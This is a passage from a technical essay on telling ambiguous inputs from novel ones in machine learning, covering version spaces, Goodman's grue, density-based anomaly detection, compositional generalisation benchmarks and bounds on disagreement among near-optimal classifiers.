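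The method is less successful when there are more features to find. In another test, each picture was a collage of four images, any of which was enough to predict the label in training. Lee and colleagues then measured how well the best head for each part could classify pictures by that part alone, where guessing would score 50 percent:

| Part of the collage | Two heads | Four heads | Upper bound |
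|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House numbers | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Everyday objects | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Even with four heads, none learned much about the everyday objects, although a rule based on those objects would also fit the labels. Agreement among trained heads is therefore weak evidence that an input is unambiguous, because training may have missed a rival hypothesis.

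### If every rule counts, every input is ambiguous

The definition has the opposite problem if the hypothesis class is too large. Suppose a rule f fits the training examples, and x is an input that isn't among them. A rule g that gives the same answer as f everywhere except at x fits the examples just as well. So if the class contains every possible rule, A(x) is 1 for every unlabelled input, and another cow on grass is as ambiguous as a cow on sand.

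*The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a program that predicts whether a user will read an article from yes-or-no features such as "crime" and "music". There are 16 possible combinations of features, and the program has seen five. If any rule is allowed, 2¹¹ = 2,048 rules fit what it has seen. For each of the 11 remaining combinations, exactly half of those rules predict that the user will read the article, so the program can't generalize at all.

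The textbook's program avoids this ambiguity by considering only rules that are a list of conditions that must all hold. This restriction lets it predict that the user won't read a music article that isn't about crime, even though it has never seen one. But if the user does read it, no rule of this form fits the data and the version space is empty, because the restriction removed the ambiguity by excluding the correct rule.

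A smaller ε can't replace such a restriction. It excludes rules that make mistakes on inputs that occur often in training, as it did for the background rule once 100 cows stood on sand. But a rule that differs from the others only on inputs that never occur in training makes no extra mistakes there, so no value of ε excludes it. Limiting the rivals on a novel input requires either a restricted class or a prior that gives some rules more weight than others.

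One common kind of prior halves a rule's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. Under such a prior, an arbitrary exception that takes 20 bits to describe reduces a rule's weight by a factor of about a million. A(x) is still 1, because it doesn't depend on the weights. To make it useful, one can discard rules below some minimum weight before taking the maximum, or instead measure what share of the total weight belongs to the rules that give each answer.

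### Grue

The twentieth-century American philosopher Nelson Goodman found the general form of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* presents it with a gemologist who has examined many emeralds before some time t and found all of them green. Goodman defined the word "grue", which applies to things examined before t if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald the gemologist has examined is therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, so both hypotheses belong to the near-optimal set. They disagree about every emerald first examined after t, so those emeralds lie in the disagreement region.

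A similar rule for the cows and camels would classify photographs taken before 2030 by the animal and later ones by the background. Filan's Bitcoin example is also a version of grue, with the length of the blockchain instead of the date.

Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, sees only two possible responses to the riddle. Either the argument about green emeralds is bad, like the one about grue emeralds, which means giving up on learning from experience, or "green" and "grue" differ in some relevant way.

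The Stanford Encyclopedia explains why we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before t if they are blue and to all other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so for that person the definition of "green" mentions a time. Mentioning a time isn't always a fault either. The encyclopedia's supplement *Projectibility* notes that cosmologists can reasonably use the concept of occurring within 30 milliseconds of the Big Bang.

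Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. When two hypotheses have equally good records, the one whose words people have used more in past predictions takes precedence. People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in almost none, so they choose "green". This describes how people choose, and Goodman thought no deeper justification was available. It also makes the choice depend on the history of a language, which a learning program lacks unless someone supplies it, for instance by training the program first on many other tasks.

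Another reply is that green is a natural property and grue isn't. Speaks mentions the suggestion that whether something is grue depends on when it was observed, while whether it is green doesn't. This places the difference in the world instead of in language, which helps if the goal is to predict correctly. But it is hard to say which properties are natural without relying on the judgments the theory was supposed to justify. For photographs, someone would have to specify in advance that "cow" is a natural category and "cow before 2030" isn't. A programmer can do this by hand for a few features but not for millions of pixels.

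Preferring the simpler hypothesis is the reply closest to what learning programs do. "Green" is shorter to define than "grue" in English, but "grue" would be shorter for someone who started with "grue" and "bleen". If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program, changing the programming language changes every length by at most a fixed amount, so it can't reverse a large enough difference between hypotheses. But the difference between green and grue may be smaller than that fixed amount.

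Even when there is an agreed measure of simplicity, the simplest rule may be the wrong one. In CoinRun, a platform game, researchers trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so "go right" and "get the coin" fit all of its reward data equally well. *Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly...*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes "go right" as the simpler rule. Standard agents learn to go right and ignore the coin when it is somewhere else.

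A measure of ambiguity only needs the correct rule to be simple enough to be on the shortlist, not to be the simplest. In CoinRun, a list of the two simplest rules might be enough, because a learner with both would notice that they conflict when the coin moves.

In his AXRP interview, Armstrong makes a related argument about an AI that learns from videos of happy people. The best-fitting hypothesis is that the goal concerns the videos themselves, since they match the training data exactly. The hypothesis that the goal concerns actual happy humans ranks lower, but Armstrong expects it to be far above hypotheses about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He says he strongly believes this but hasn't proven it. If he is right, a short list of candidates could include the intended goal without including every variant of grue.

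### Which rivals count

The number of candidate hypotheses also depends on how finely one divides the input. Armstrong's example uses stacked digits, either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. Armstrong told Filan that having only two candidates reflects "a human judgment of what features are important".

The number of rules that fit depends heavily on that judgment. If we cut each digit into a left half and a right half, there are four features and 16 possible images, two of them labelled. If we allow any rule based on these features, 2¹⁴ = 16,384 rules fit the labels. Dividing the digits further, down to individual curves, would make the number vastly larger.

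Lee and colleagues' second definition reduces the number by treating two near-optimal rules as the same if they give the same answers on every input in a chosen unlabelled set. Suppose that set contains two images, a zero above a one and a one above a zero, with each digit whole. The 16,384 rules then fall into four groups, one for each possible pair of answers on the two images. These match the four cow and camel rules, with the top digit in place of the animal and the bottom digit in place of the background. A rule based on the upper-left half and a rule based on the upper-right half belong to the same group because they give the same answers on both images.

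But the unlabelled images someone chooses to collect limit the disagreements a learner can find. For example, a learner that has seen only whole digits could end up with one head that uses the upper-left half and another that uses the lower-left half. If it later receives an image whose left halves come from zeros and right halves from ones, both heads will answer "zero", although a rule based on either right half fits the training labels equally well and answers "one".

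## New combinations of familiar features

The cow on sand is ambiguous because the four rules that fit the training data disagree about it. Whether it is also novel depends on how we describe it. Half of the 1,000 training photographs show a cow and half show sand, so p(cow) and p(sand) are both 0.5, but no photograph shows the two together. The table gives the probability of three kinds of photograph under four descriptions. A low probability means high novelty.

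| Description | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and ground, scored separately and multiplied | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Animal and ground as a pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ground alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Animal and "match", scored separately and multiplied | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Scoring each feature by its marginal density makes a cow on sand look as ordinary as a cow on grass, because marginal densities carry no information about which features occur together. The joint density of animal and background, however, is zero for the cow on sand.

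The ground-alone row describes a network that has learned to sort by background. Its activations for the cow on sand are the same as for a camel on sand, much as the dogs' activations overlapped with the cats' in the experiment by Li and colleagues. A network that encodes both animal and ground would separate the cow from the camel. Suppose it uses one activation for the animal and one for the ground, each centred on +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The cow on sand is then 2 units, or 20 standard deviations, from the centre of either training class.

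In the last row, "match" records whether the animal stands on its usual ground. Animal and match together carry the same information as animal and ground, since either pair determines the other. But every training photograph is a match, so describing the cow on sand by animal and match gives it a feature value that never occurred in training. The same photograph is a new combination of familiar features when described by animal and ground.

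Scoring the full combination isn't a safe default either. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations, and 1,000 photographs can cover at most 0.1 percent of them. Almost any new photograph, even an ordinary cow on grass, would count as novel. Larger collections have the same problem. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tabulated adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, and found that plausible pairs such as "melted apple" rarely or never occurred.

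### Density depends on the coordinates

Even a single feature can look ordinary or rare depending on the scale. If a factory makes square tiles whose sides x are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, the density of x is 1 everywhere, so no size is more unusual than another. But when the same tiles are measured by area, y = x², the large ones look rarer than the small ones. Tiles with sides between 0.10 and 0.11 metres make up 1 percent of the output, and their areas fall in an interval 0.0021 wide, so their density is about 4.8. Tiles with sides between 0.90 and 0.91 metres also make up 1 percent, but their areas cover an interval 0.0181 wide, so their density is only about 0.55.

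The general rule is the change-of-variables formula. For an invertible map y = f(x),

p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |dy/dx|,

which is 1/(2x) for the tiles. With several features, the absolute value of the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of all the partial derivatives, replaces |dy/dx|. Density falls where the map spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

A detector that flags the 5 percent of tiles with the lowest probability density would flag the largest ones, with sides above 0.95 metres, if it measured tiles by area. If it measured them by the number of tiles per square metre, 1/x², it would flag the smallest, with sides below 0.05 metres.

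In *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, Le Lan and Dinh argue that whether something is an anomaly is a fact about the thing itself, so with unlimited data the verdict shouldn't change under a continuous invertible change of description. Density detectors violate this principle even when they use the true density. Le Lan and Dinh prove that if the density is positive throughout a convex region, then for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible map under which the density at every point equals that score. The map changes only one coordinate, stretching it where the desired density is lower than the real one and squeezing it where it is higher. A suitable map can therefore reverse the ranking of any two inputs.

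Le Lan and Dinh prove that, with two or more features, this problem can persist even when the features must follow a fixed distribution, such as a Gaussian, as some networks require. Their map takes a small region in which the points are evenly spread and rotates its inner part by half a turn, with the rotation fading to nothing at the edge. This swaps two points without changing the overall distribution, so an ordinary input and an anomaly can trade densities while the features remain exactly Gaussian.

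They also give an example that needs no contrived map. In a picture of 15,625 pixels, nearly all are close to black and about one in a thousand is white. The near-black pixels vary over a range of colours 1,000 times larger than the white ones do, so the two groups have the same density. The detector flags only a particular dark grey, although most people would call the white pixels the anomalies.

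The proofs show that bad maps exist, but not that they are commonly used. Le Lan and Dinh accept that few practitioners tamper with their inputs, but argue that every photograph has already been transformed in ways nobody chose with anomalies in mind, such as by the response of the camera's sensor and by shrinking the image. How much these ordinary steps distort the ranking is an empirical question.

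### The likelihood ratio and lost information

The likelihood ratio avoids the problem because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose a second factory makes tiles with density 2x, so large sizes are more common. At x = 0.9, the second factory's density is 1.8 and the first's is 1, so the ratio is 1.8. In terms of area, the densities are 1 and 0.56, and the ratio is still 1.8.

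Anyone who uses a density detector implicitly assumes that anomalies are spread evenly, and switching from side to area changes that assumption from evenly by side to evenly by area. Le Lan and Dinh prefer density ratios partly because ratios make this assumption explicit.

The ratio can change when the representation discards information. Suppose new photographs show the four combinations of animal and ground equally often, 25 percent each. Using both features, the ratio is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for a cow on grass and infinite for a cow on sand. The detector flags every mismatched photograph without a false alarm, but its AUROC is 0.75 because the other half of the new photographs look exactly like training ones. If the representation keeps only the ground, grass and sand each make up half of both sets, so the ratio is 1 for every photograph and the AUROC is 0.5. The result is the same if it keeps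 only the animal.

### Atoms and compounds

Measuring how new a combination is, separately from how new its parts are, requires a list of the parts. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, call the parts atoms and their combinations compounds. A learner might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on "Who produced Inception?" Every word and question pattern in the test question is familiar, but the combination is new.

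Their method compares how often each atom occurs in the training set and the test set, then does the same for compounds. It uses the Chernoff coefficient, which for two lists of frequencies p (training) and q (test) is

C_α = Σ p^α · q^(1−α).

The coefficient is 1 when the lists are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. The divergence is 1 − C_α. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms, which treats the two sets symmetrically. For compounds they set it to 0.1, so that whether a compound occurs in training at all matters more than how often it occurs.

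If the test set is half cows on sand and half camels on grass, each of the four atoms is as common as in the original training set, so the atom divergence is 0. The two sets share no compounds, so the compound divergence is 1. If 100 of the 500 training cows had stood on sand, the compound divergence would be about 0.57. With α = 0.5, it would be 0.78, because that setting gives more weight to how rare these cows are in training.

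Keysers and colleagues applied this to CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions about films and people, which they generated from 443 rules. The task is to translate each question into a database query. The atoms are the rules, and the compounds are patterns of rules applied together. The researchers trained three kinds of network on about 96,000 questions. Accuracy was 97.4 to 98.5 percent when the test questions were a random sample, but 14.9 to 18.9 percent when the atom divergence was at most 0.02 and the compound divergence was about 0.7. The networks often left out part of the question, such as "female" in a question about a female film producer. Across many ways of dividing the data, compound divergence explained 81 to 88 percent of the variance in accuracy, while differences in question and query length explained 11 to 22 percent.

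These divergences describe whole data sets, so they can't be used to flag a single photograph. They also depend on the list of atoms, which Keysers and colleagues had because they wrote the rules that generated the questions. If "match" were an atom for the cows and camels, a test set of mismatched pairs would have a high atom divergence.

### Recent models

Uselis and colleagues ran a similar test with pictures. Each picture has two labelled features, such as the colour and identity of a digit, and each feature has n possible values. The network trains on only k combinations for each value and is tested on the rest. The cows and camels example is the case n = 2, k = 1.

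With n = 3 and k = 1, increasing the training data fourfold still left accuracy 60 to 80 points lower on unseen combinations than on seen ones. The added data is like the extra thousand cows on grass, since each colour still occurs with only one digit. The result for k = 2 is more informative because colour alone no longer determines the digit. Red, for example, might occur with both 0 and 1. Yet accuracy on digits fell from nearly 100 percent on seen combinations to roughly 22 percent on unseen ones, worse than a random guess among three. The network may have learned rules such as "a red digit is never a 2", which held for every training picture.

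Networks did better when they were trained on more of the combinations. Those trained on at least 75 percent of them usually classified more than 90 percent of pictures with unseen combinations correctly. Large pretrained networks, such as CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, did better than chance with as few as two combinations per feature value but were far from perfect.

In a later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, the same researchers, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), study what a network's activations must look like if it classifies unseen combinations correctly. Under standard training, and if retraining on a different permitted set of combinations leaves the predictions unchanged, the activations must be a sum of one vector per feature, with the vectors for different features varying at right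 angles to each other. CLIP and other pretrained networks partly have this structure, and networks that fit it more closely do better on unseen combinations. In a network with this structure, the activations for a cow on sand lie far from those of both training classes, so a distance score would flag the image even though the network classifies the animal correctly.

Models that take both pictures and text still have trouble with unusual combinations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 such models on 124 misleading correlations, and even the best ones often relied on those correlations. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL, did little better than chance on pictures of objects in atypical uses, such as a banana as a phone. These models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since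 appeared. It is also hard to say which combinations are new to a commercial model because, as *COGITAO* (2025) notes, developers don't disclose the training data.

A system can try to handle a new combination by splitting it up so that the model never sees it whole. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies harnesses, the programs that pass inputs to a language model and act on its outputs. The harness in the paper keeps a long document outside the model and lets the model write code that sends short pieces to other language model calls. After training only on short tasks, the system improved on tasks 2 to 64 times longer, and by more than the same model without a harness. Zhang and colleagues describe each call as "locally in-distribution", even though the whole task is new. They use "in-distribution" loosely, for prompts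 that a model can reasonably answer, and they checked whether the calls were reliable but not whether similar prompts occurred in training. The results are therefore evidence that the pieces were easy, but not that they were familiar in the sense of density.

### The ugly duckling theorem

All of these measurements start from features that someone has chosen. In the 1960s, the pattern recognition theorist Satosi Watanabe showed that without such a choice, every pair of objects is equally similar, if similarity means the number of shared predicates. A predicate here is any yes-or-no property, so each one picks out a set of objects. With n objects there are 2ⁿ sets, and any two objects are both in exactly 2ⁿ⁻² of them. Watanabe called this the ugly duckling theorem, because it makes a duckling and a swan as similar as two swans.

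The four kinds of photograph give 16 predicates, and any two kinds share four. The cow on sand and the cow on grass share "is a cow", "is a cow or stands on grass", "is a cow or stands on sand" and the trivial "is a cow or a camel". The cow on sand and the camel on grass also share four, including "animal and ground don't match". We can call the two cows the more similar pair only if we give "is a cow" more weight than "animal and ground don't match".

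This undermines nearest-neighbour distance as well as similarity. If distance is the number of predicates on which two photographs differ, any two photographs of different kinds differ on 8 of the 16 predicates. Adding the X-ray as a fifth kind makes every such distance 16 out of 32, so the X-ray and the cow on sand are equally far from the training data.

In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson separates the argument into three premises: the theorem about predicates, the claim that every predicate corresponds to a property, and the claim that resemblance depends on the number of shared properties. Together they imply that a raven is as much like a writing desk as it is like a magpie. Blumson argues that denying that predicates such as "is a cow or stands on sand" name real properties often fails to solve the problem. For example, the philosopher David Armstrong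 accepted conjunctive properties but not negative or disjunctive ones, and Blumson argues that this leaves each object with at most one property, so that no two different objects resemble each other at all. Blumson instead rejects the third premise and weights shared properties by how natural or important they are.

This is the grue problem applied to objects instead of predictions, and one theorem in Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) covers both problems. The proposed remedies are also similar. For example, *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) gives more weight to predicates that a shorter computer program can generate.

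### Is novelty only a matter of description?

The theorem shows that similarity requires weights, but not that all weights are equally good. Some facts about novelty don't depend on the weights. If cows on sand have probability zero in the training distribution, they have probability zero under every invertible description. The result about reversing rankings doesn't apply in that case, because it assumes a density that is positive everywhere. Le Lan and Dinh defend the assumption by noting that even slight Gaussian noise makes every picture possible. In practice, it is also hard to establish that a probability is zero. If 0.3 percent of photographs showed a cow on sand, a set of 1,000 would still contain none about one time in 20.

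A causal model specifies what produces the picture and what can change separately, which gives a reason to prefer some descriptions. An image editor can replace the cow with a camel and leave the ground alone, but replacing the animal while keeping "match" the same means changing the ground too. This favours animal and ground as the basic features because of what happens when someone intervenes, not just as a matter of wording. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) uses image-editing models in this way to break up pairs of objects that usually occur together, then measures how much the usual pairing affects a model's answers. However, the causal model has to come from outside the 1,000 photographs, which would be the same whether or not animal and ground can vary separately.

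The task can also narrow the choice of features. A learner could keep only the features that help some well-fitting rule predict the label, which would keep the animal and the ground and drop the time of day and the hot-air balloon. A joint score on the remaining features flags the cow on sand and ignores the balloon. But those features cannot represent what is strange about the X-ray, and the score now depends on the labels, which novelty in the strict sense does not. A supervisor who knows that only the animal matters would drop the ground too, and the score would then no longer flag the cow on sand.

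## Whether well-fitting hypotheses can disagree on a familiar input

Rules that fit the cow and camel photographs can disagree about a cow on sand without increasing their training error. However, cows on grass make up half of the training photographs, so a rule that called them all camels would be wrong on half of the training set and would drop out of the near-optimal set. The same reasoning limits disagreement on any input that the training data covers well.

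### The 2ε bound

Suppose that hypotheses f and g each err on at most a share ε of the training distribution. Wherever they give different answers, at most one answer matches the label, so at least one hypothesis errs. Every input on which they differ therefore lies in the region where f errs or the region where g errs, and each region has probability at most ε. So

P(f(x) ≠ g(x)) ≤ P(f errs) + P(g errs) ≤ 2ε.

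With ε = 0.01, the two hypotheses differ on at most 2 percent of the training distribution. This bound holds for any number of classes, any hypothesis class and any representation. Two hypotheses reach it only if their errors don't overlap. If both mislabel the same 10 cows as camels, they agree on all 10.

Lee and colleagues note that near-optimal rules make nearly identical predictions on the training distribution when ε is small, so their method, DivDis, needs unlabelled inputs from outside that distribution to tell the rules apart.

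The bound limits how many inputs the hypotheses can disagree on, but it doesn't limit how far apart their answers can be on each one. A forecaster with a mean squared error of 0.01 can be off by about 3.2 on one input in a thousand if it is perfect on the rest. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) searched for the starting points where time-series models of nearly equal accuracy disagreed most, and found extremely large differences at some of them.

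### Noisy labels

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) prove that if the best hypothesis in a class has error R, any other with error at most R + ε disagrees with it on at most 2R + ε of the training data. The bound weakens as ε or R grows, and in many problems even the best hypothesis errs often. One of their data sets covers 5,380 people scored by COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The best linear rule for predicting rearrest had an error of 32.7 percent, so a rule with an error one percentage point higher could disagree with it on up to 66.4 percent of people. The largest disagreement their search found was on 17 percent.

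A tighter limit requires separating the errors that a better rule could avoid from those that no rule could. For a label that is either 0 or 1, let η(x) be the probability that the label of x is 1. The best possible rule, f*, answers 1 when η(x) is above one half and 0 otherwise. If η(x) = 0.9, answering 1 is wrong 10 percent of the time and answering 0 is wrong 90 percent of the time, so departing from f* adds 80 points of error on that input. In general, it adds |2η(x) − 1|. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, use this to write a rule's excess error, meaning its error minus that of f*, as

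excess(f) = E[ |2η(x) − 1| · 1{f(x) ≠ f*(x)} ].

E is the average over the training distribution, and the last factor is 1 where f departs from f* and 0 elsewhere. With only two labels, one of f and g must depart from f* wherever they differ. Adding their excess errors therefore gives

E[ |2η(x) − 1| · 1{f(x) ≠ g(x)} ] ≤ excess(f) + excess(g).

Without noise, |2η(x) − 1| is 1 everywhere and this is the earlier bound. With noise, a disputed input counts for less the more evenly its labels split. The table shows the largest share of the distribution on which two hypotheses can differ if each has an excess error of 1 percent and all the disputed inputs are equally noisy:

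| Chance of the likelier label | Error added by departing from f* | Largest share in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.5% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 5% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 20% |
| 51% | 0.02 | 100% |

If every label is wrong 10 percent of the time, the two hypotheses each have a total error of 11 percent. The first bound then allows them to differ on up to 22 percent of inputs, while the noisy form allows at most 2.5 percent. Hypotheses whose error is close to that of f* can disagree on a large share of common inputs only where the labels are wrong nearly half the time.

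### When every hypothesis in the class is poor

The excess error is relative to the best possible rule, which the hypothesis class may not contain. Marx and colleagues construct a noise-free case in which the best rules in the class still disagree on half of the data. Each of 100 training points has two yes-or-no features, with 25 points for each combination, and the label is positive if exactly one feature is present. No linear rule can reproduce these labels. The best linear rules get three of the four combinations right, and there are four such rules, each wrong on a different combination. Any two of them differ on 50 points, the maximum of 2ε for ε = 0.25, and for every point some pair gives different answers.

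All of these inputs are familiar and labeled, and more points of the same four kinds would not eliminate any of the rules. But with a small ε, the near-optimal set is empty, because every linear rule has an error of at least 25 percent. The disagreement is a sign that the class is too weak, and the data can be used to correct this.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove a general result of this kind. Suppose that two models assign probabilities that differ by more than 0.2 for 10 percent of a population. If we split these people by which model gives the higher probability, at least one group will contain 5 percent or more of the population. In that group, the models' average predictions differ by more than 0.2, so at least one average is more than 0.1 away from the outcome's true frequency. With enough data to measure that frequency,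 we can tell which model is wrong and shift its predictions for the group to match, which lowers its squared error. Repeating this must eventually bring the models close together, because squared error can't fall below zero. The bound in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) gives at most 1,000 corrections in this example for a model that starts with a squared error of 0.25.

Two of the four linear rules disagree only when the first feature is present, where one answers "positive" and the other "negative". Half of the disputed points are positive, so the procedure moves both predictions there to 0.5. The corrected models agree everywhere, and each has half its original squared error, but neither has learned that the second feature determines the label on those points. Roth and colleagues say that they guarantee agreement, not truth. They also note that the corrected models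 need not belong to the original class, and they say that equally good but conflicting models persist because the class is restricted.

### One rival or all of them

The 2ε bound limits how often any two hypotheses disagree, but the disagreement region contains every input on which any pair in the near-optimal set disagrees. In the COMPAS data, the linear rule that differed most from the best one gave a different prediction for 17 percent of people, but 44 percent of people received a different prediction from at least one rule whose error was within a percentage point of the best rule's. Marx and colleagues also fitted 1,100 linear models with an ordinary statistical package, and the corresponding figures were 7 and 10 percent, so this convenient sample of models understated the disagreement, as with retrained neural networks.

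The disagreement coefficient measures how much larger the region can be than the dispute with any single rival. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, defines it for a hypothesis h by first collecting all hypotheses in the class that differ from h on at most a share r of the distribution. If B(h, r) is this collection and DIS(B(h, r)) is the set of inputs on which any two of its members differ, the coefficient is

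θ_h = sup over r > 0 of P(DIS(B(h, r))) / r,

where sup means the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes it informally as the rate at which the disagreement region collapses as the hypotheses get closer to h. If h is the true rule and the labels have no noise, a hypothesis's error is the share of inputs on which it differs from h. B(h, ε) is then the near-optimal set, and the disagreement region has probability at most θ_h·ε.

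The factory's tiles have sides spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre. Suppose a customer accepts only sides between 0.40 and 0.42 metres, and the hypothesis class contains every rule that accepts a single interval. With ε = 0.01, a near-optimal rule can move either end of the interval by at most 0.01 metres, so the disagreement region consists of the tiles between 0.39 and 0.43 metres, or 4 percent of the output. With ε = 0.03, a near-optimal rule can reject every tile the customer accepts, for an error of 2 percent, and accept an interval 0.01 metres wide anywhere else, for another 1 percent. For every tile, some near-optimal rule therefore accepts it and another rejects it. The disagreement region is the whole output, and A(x), the largest gap between any two near-optimal rules, is 1 for every tile. Any two of these rules still differ on at most 6 percent of tiles.

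Hanneke's formula for intervals from a to b is θ = max{1/(b − a), 4}, which gives 50 here. If the customer accepted every tile above some size, the coefficient would be 2, and the disagreement region would be a strip around the cut-off no larger than 2ε. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which n equally likely inputs all lie in the disagreement region and the coefficient at an error rate of 1/n is n. This happens when a class allows an arbitrary exception for each input, as in the grue problem. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) uses the same definition but counts points in a finite data set, so the coefficient can describe a particular collection of inputs.

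Familiar inputs can therefore be ambiguous according to A(x), but this may reflect only a few unusual rules. The share of pairs that disagree is harder to inflate, because however we weight the near-optimal rules, two drawn at random disagree on average on at most 2ε of the distribution. With ε = 0.01, the inputs on which random pairs disagree at least one time in five have a total probability of at most 10 percent.

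In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 scoring rules of nearly equal error as alternatives to RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia use to assess the risk of reoffending. About 30 percent of the people in the test set received conflicting predictions from some pair of rules, but two rules drawn at random agreed on 91 percent of people. Their general bound allows agreement as low as 54 percent for 78 rules that each err on 35 percent of people, roughly the test error of their initial scoring models. The rules they built made mostly the same mistakes, and their disagreements were concentrated near the cut-off between the two predictions. This pattern fits the noisy-label bound, although Singh and Castillo measured closeness to the cut-off by the rules' own scores, not by how evenly the outcomes split. They also required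 the rules to respond to each feature in a sensible direction and to have similar error rates across groups, which may explain some of the agreement.

### Familiar in a weaker sense

These bounds all apply to the distribution the labels came from, with inputs described in as much detail as the hypotheses use. Hypotheses that fit the labels well can still disagree on an input that is familiar in a weaker sense.

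A detector that responds only to the ground rates a cow on sand as familiar, but rules that fit the training labels can still disagree about it. They can disagree only if at least one of them uses finer features than the detector does. Two rules that used only the ground would each give every photograph with sand the same label, so if they disagreed about the cow, one of them would mislabel every camel, which is half of the training set.

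A region can also have high density but contain very little probability. Suppose 0.1 percent of the factory's tiles come from a special order with sides between 0.5000 and 0.5001 metres, and the rest are spread evenly as before. The density in that range is about 11 times as high as elsewhere, so a density detector ranks these tiles as the most ordinary. But two rules that differ only in that range disagree on at most 0.11 percent of tiles, well below the limit of 2ε, which is 2 percent for ε = 0.01. The centre of the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian is a more extreme case, since two rules could give opposite answers throughout the central region and no realistic sample would reveal it.

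A learner also has only a sample of the training distribution. The chance that 500 labelled photographs all miss a region of probability 0.1 percent is 0.999^500, or about 0.61. One such region matters little, but real collections can contain many. If photographs came in 1,000 equally common kinds, 500 labels would leave about 606 kinds without an example. Two rules that can treat each kind separately could then fit every label and still disagree on about 61 percent of new photographs. The 2ε bound would still hold, because at least one of the rules would have an error above 30 percent on the distribution, but the labels couldn't show which one. A million unlabelled photographs would include about 1,000 of each kind, and a density model fitted to them would rate every kind as familiar.

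This gap between labelled and unlabelled data is probably the most important exception. Let p be the distribution of labelled inputs and q that of unlabelled ones. If no input is more than c times as common under q as under p, then f and g differ on at most 2cε of q. For ε = 0.01, this bound is 20 percent at c = 10 and reaches 100 percent at c = 50, beyond which f and g could differ on every input. If some inputs occur only in the unlabelled data, no value of c satisfies the condition, so the bound does not apply.

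Labels can be missing for practical reasons. In Singh and Castillo's data, a former prisoner counts as not having reoffended only after five years, so the training data include no non-reoffenders released between 2015 and 2018. About 5,500 of the 17,542 releases appear in neither the training nor the test set. Many of these people probably resemble others who do have labels. If so, c is modest and the bound still limits disagreement about them.

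Pretraining makes the gap much wider. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on red squares and blue circles, where the right label for a blue square is undefined. A network pretrained on a large picture collection may have seen thousands of blue squares, none of them labelled for this task. Tamkin and colleagues found that pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels when they used their own uncertainty to choose which examples to have labelled, while models without pretraining gained nothing or did worse. They attribute the gain to the pretrained models choosing examples that distinguish the possible tasks, such as objects on atypical backgrounds. This suggests that familiarity with an input's features can help a model recognise that the input's label is in doubt.

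An input that is both familiar and ambiguous is therefore usually familiar because its separate features are common or because it resembles unlabelled data. Its full combination of features is seldom common in the labelled data, unless its labels are close to random or the hypothesis class is too weak for the task. For a pretrained classifier, the novelty score depends on which inputs count as training inputs. A blue square is ordinary among the pretraining pictures, but no labelled picture combines that colour and shape.

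## Cases where one signal fires and the other does not

We can compute both signals by hand for a regression with two features. Each hypothesis is a pair of weights (w₁, w₂) that predicts the number w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). Suppose that 50 training points lie at (1,1) and 50 at (−1,−1), and that every label equals the first feature. The weights (1, 0), which use only the first feature, fit these labels perfectly. So do the weights (0, 1), which use only the second, and every other pair that adds up to 1. The first feature stands for the animal and the second for the ground, so the input (1,−1) is the cow on sand.

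### Distance and disagreement in opposite order

Bayesian linear regression keeps all of these hypotheses and gives each a probability. It starts from a prior, which here treats each weight as a draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. It also assumes that each label contains Gaussian noise, here with variance 0.1. The training data turn the prior into a posterior, a Gaussian over pairs of weights that concentrates on the pairs that fit. Park and Blei (2023), in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, set out the standard result. If the rows of the matrix X are the training inputs, the inverse covariance of the posterior is

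Λ = XᵀX/σ² + I/τ²,

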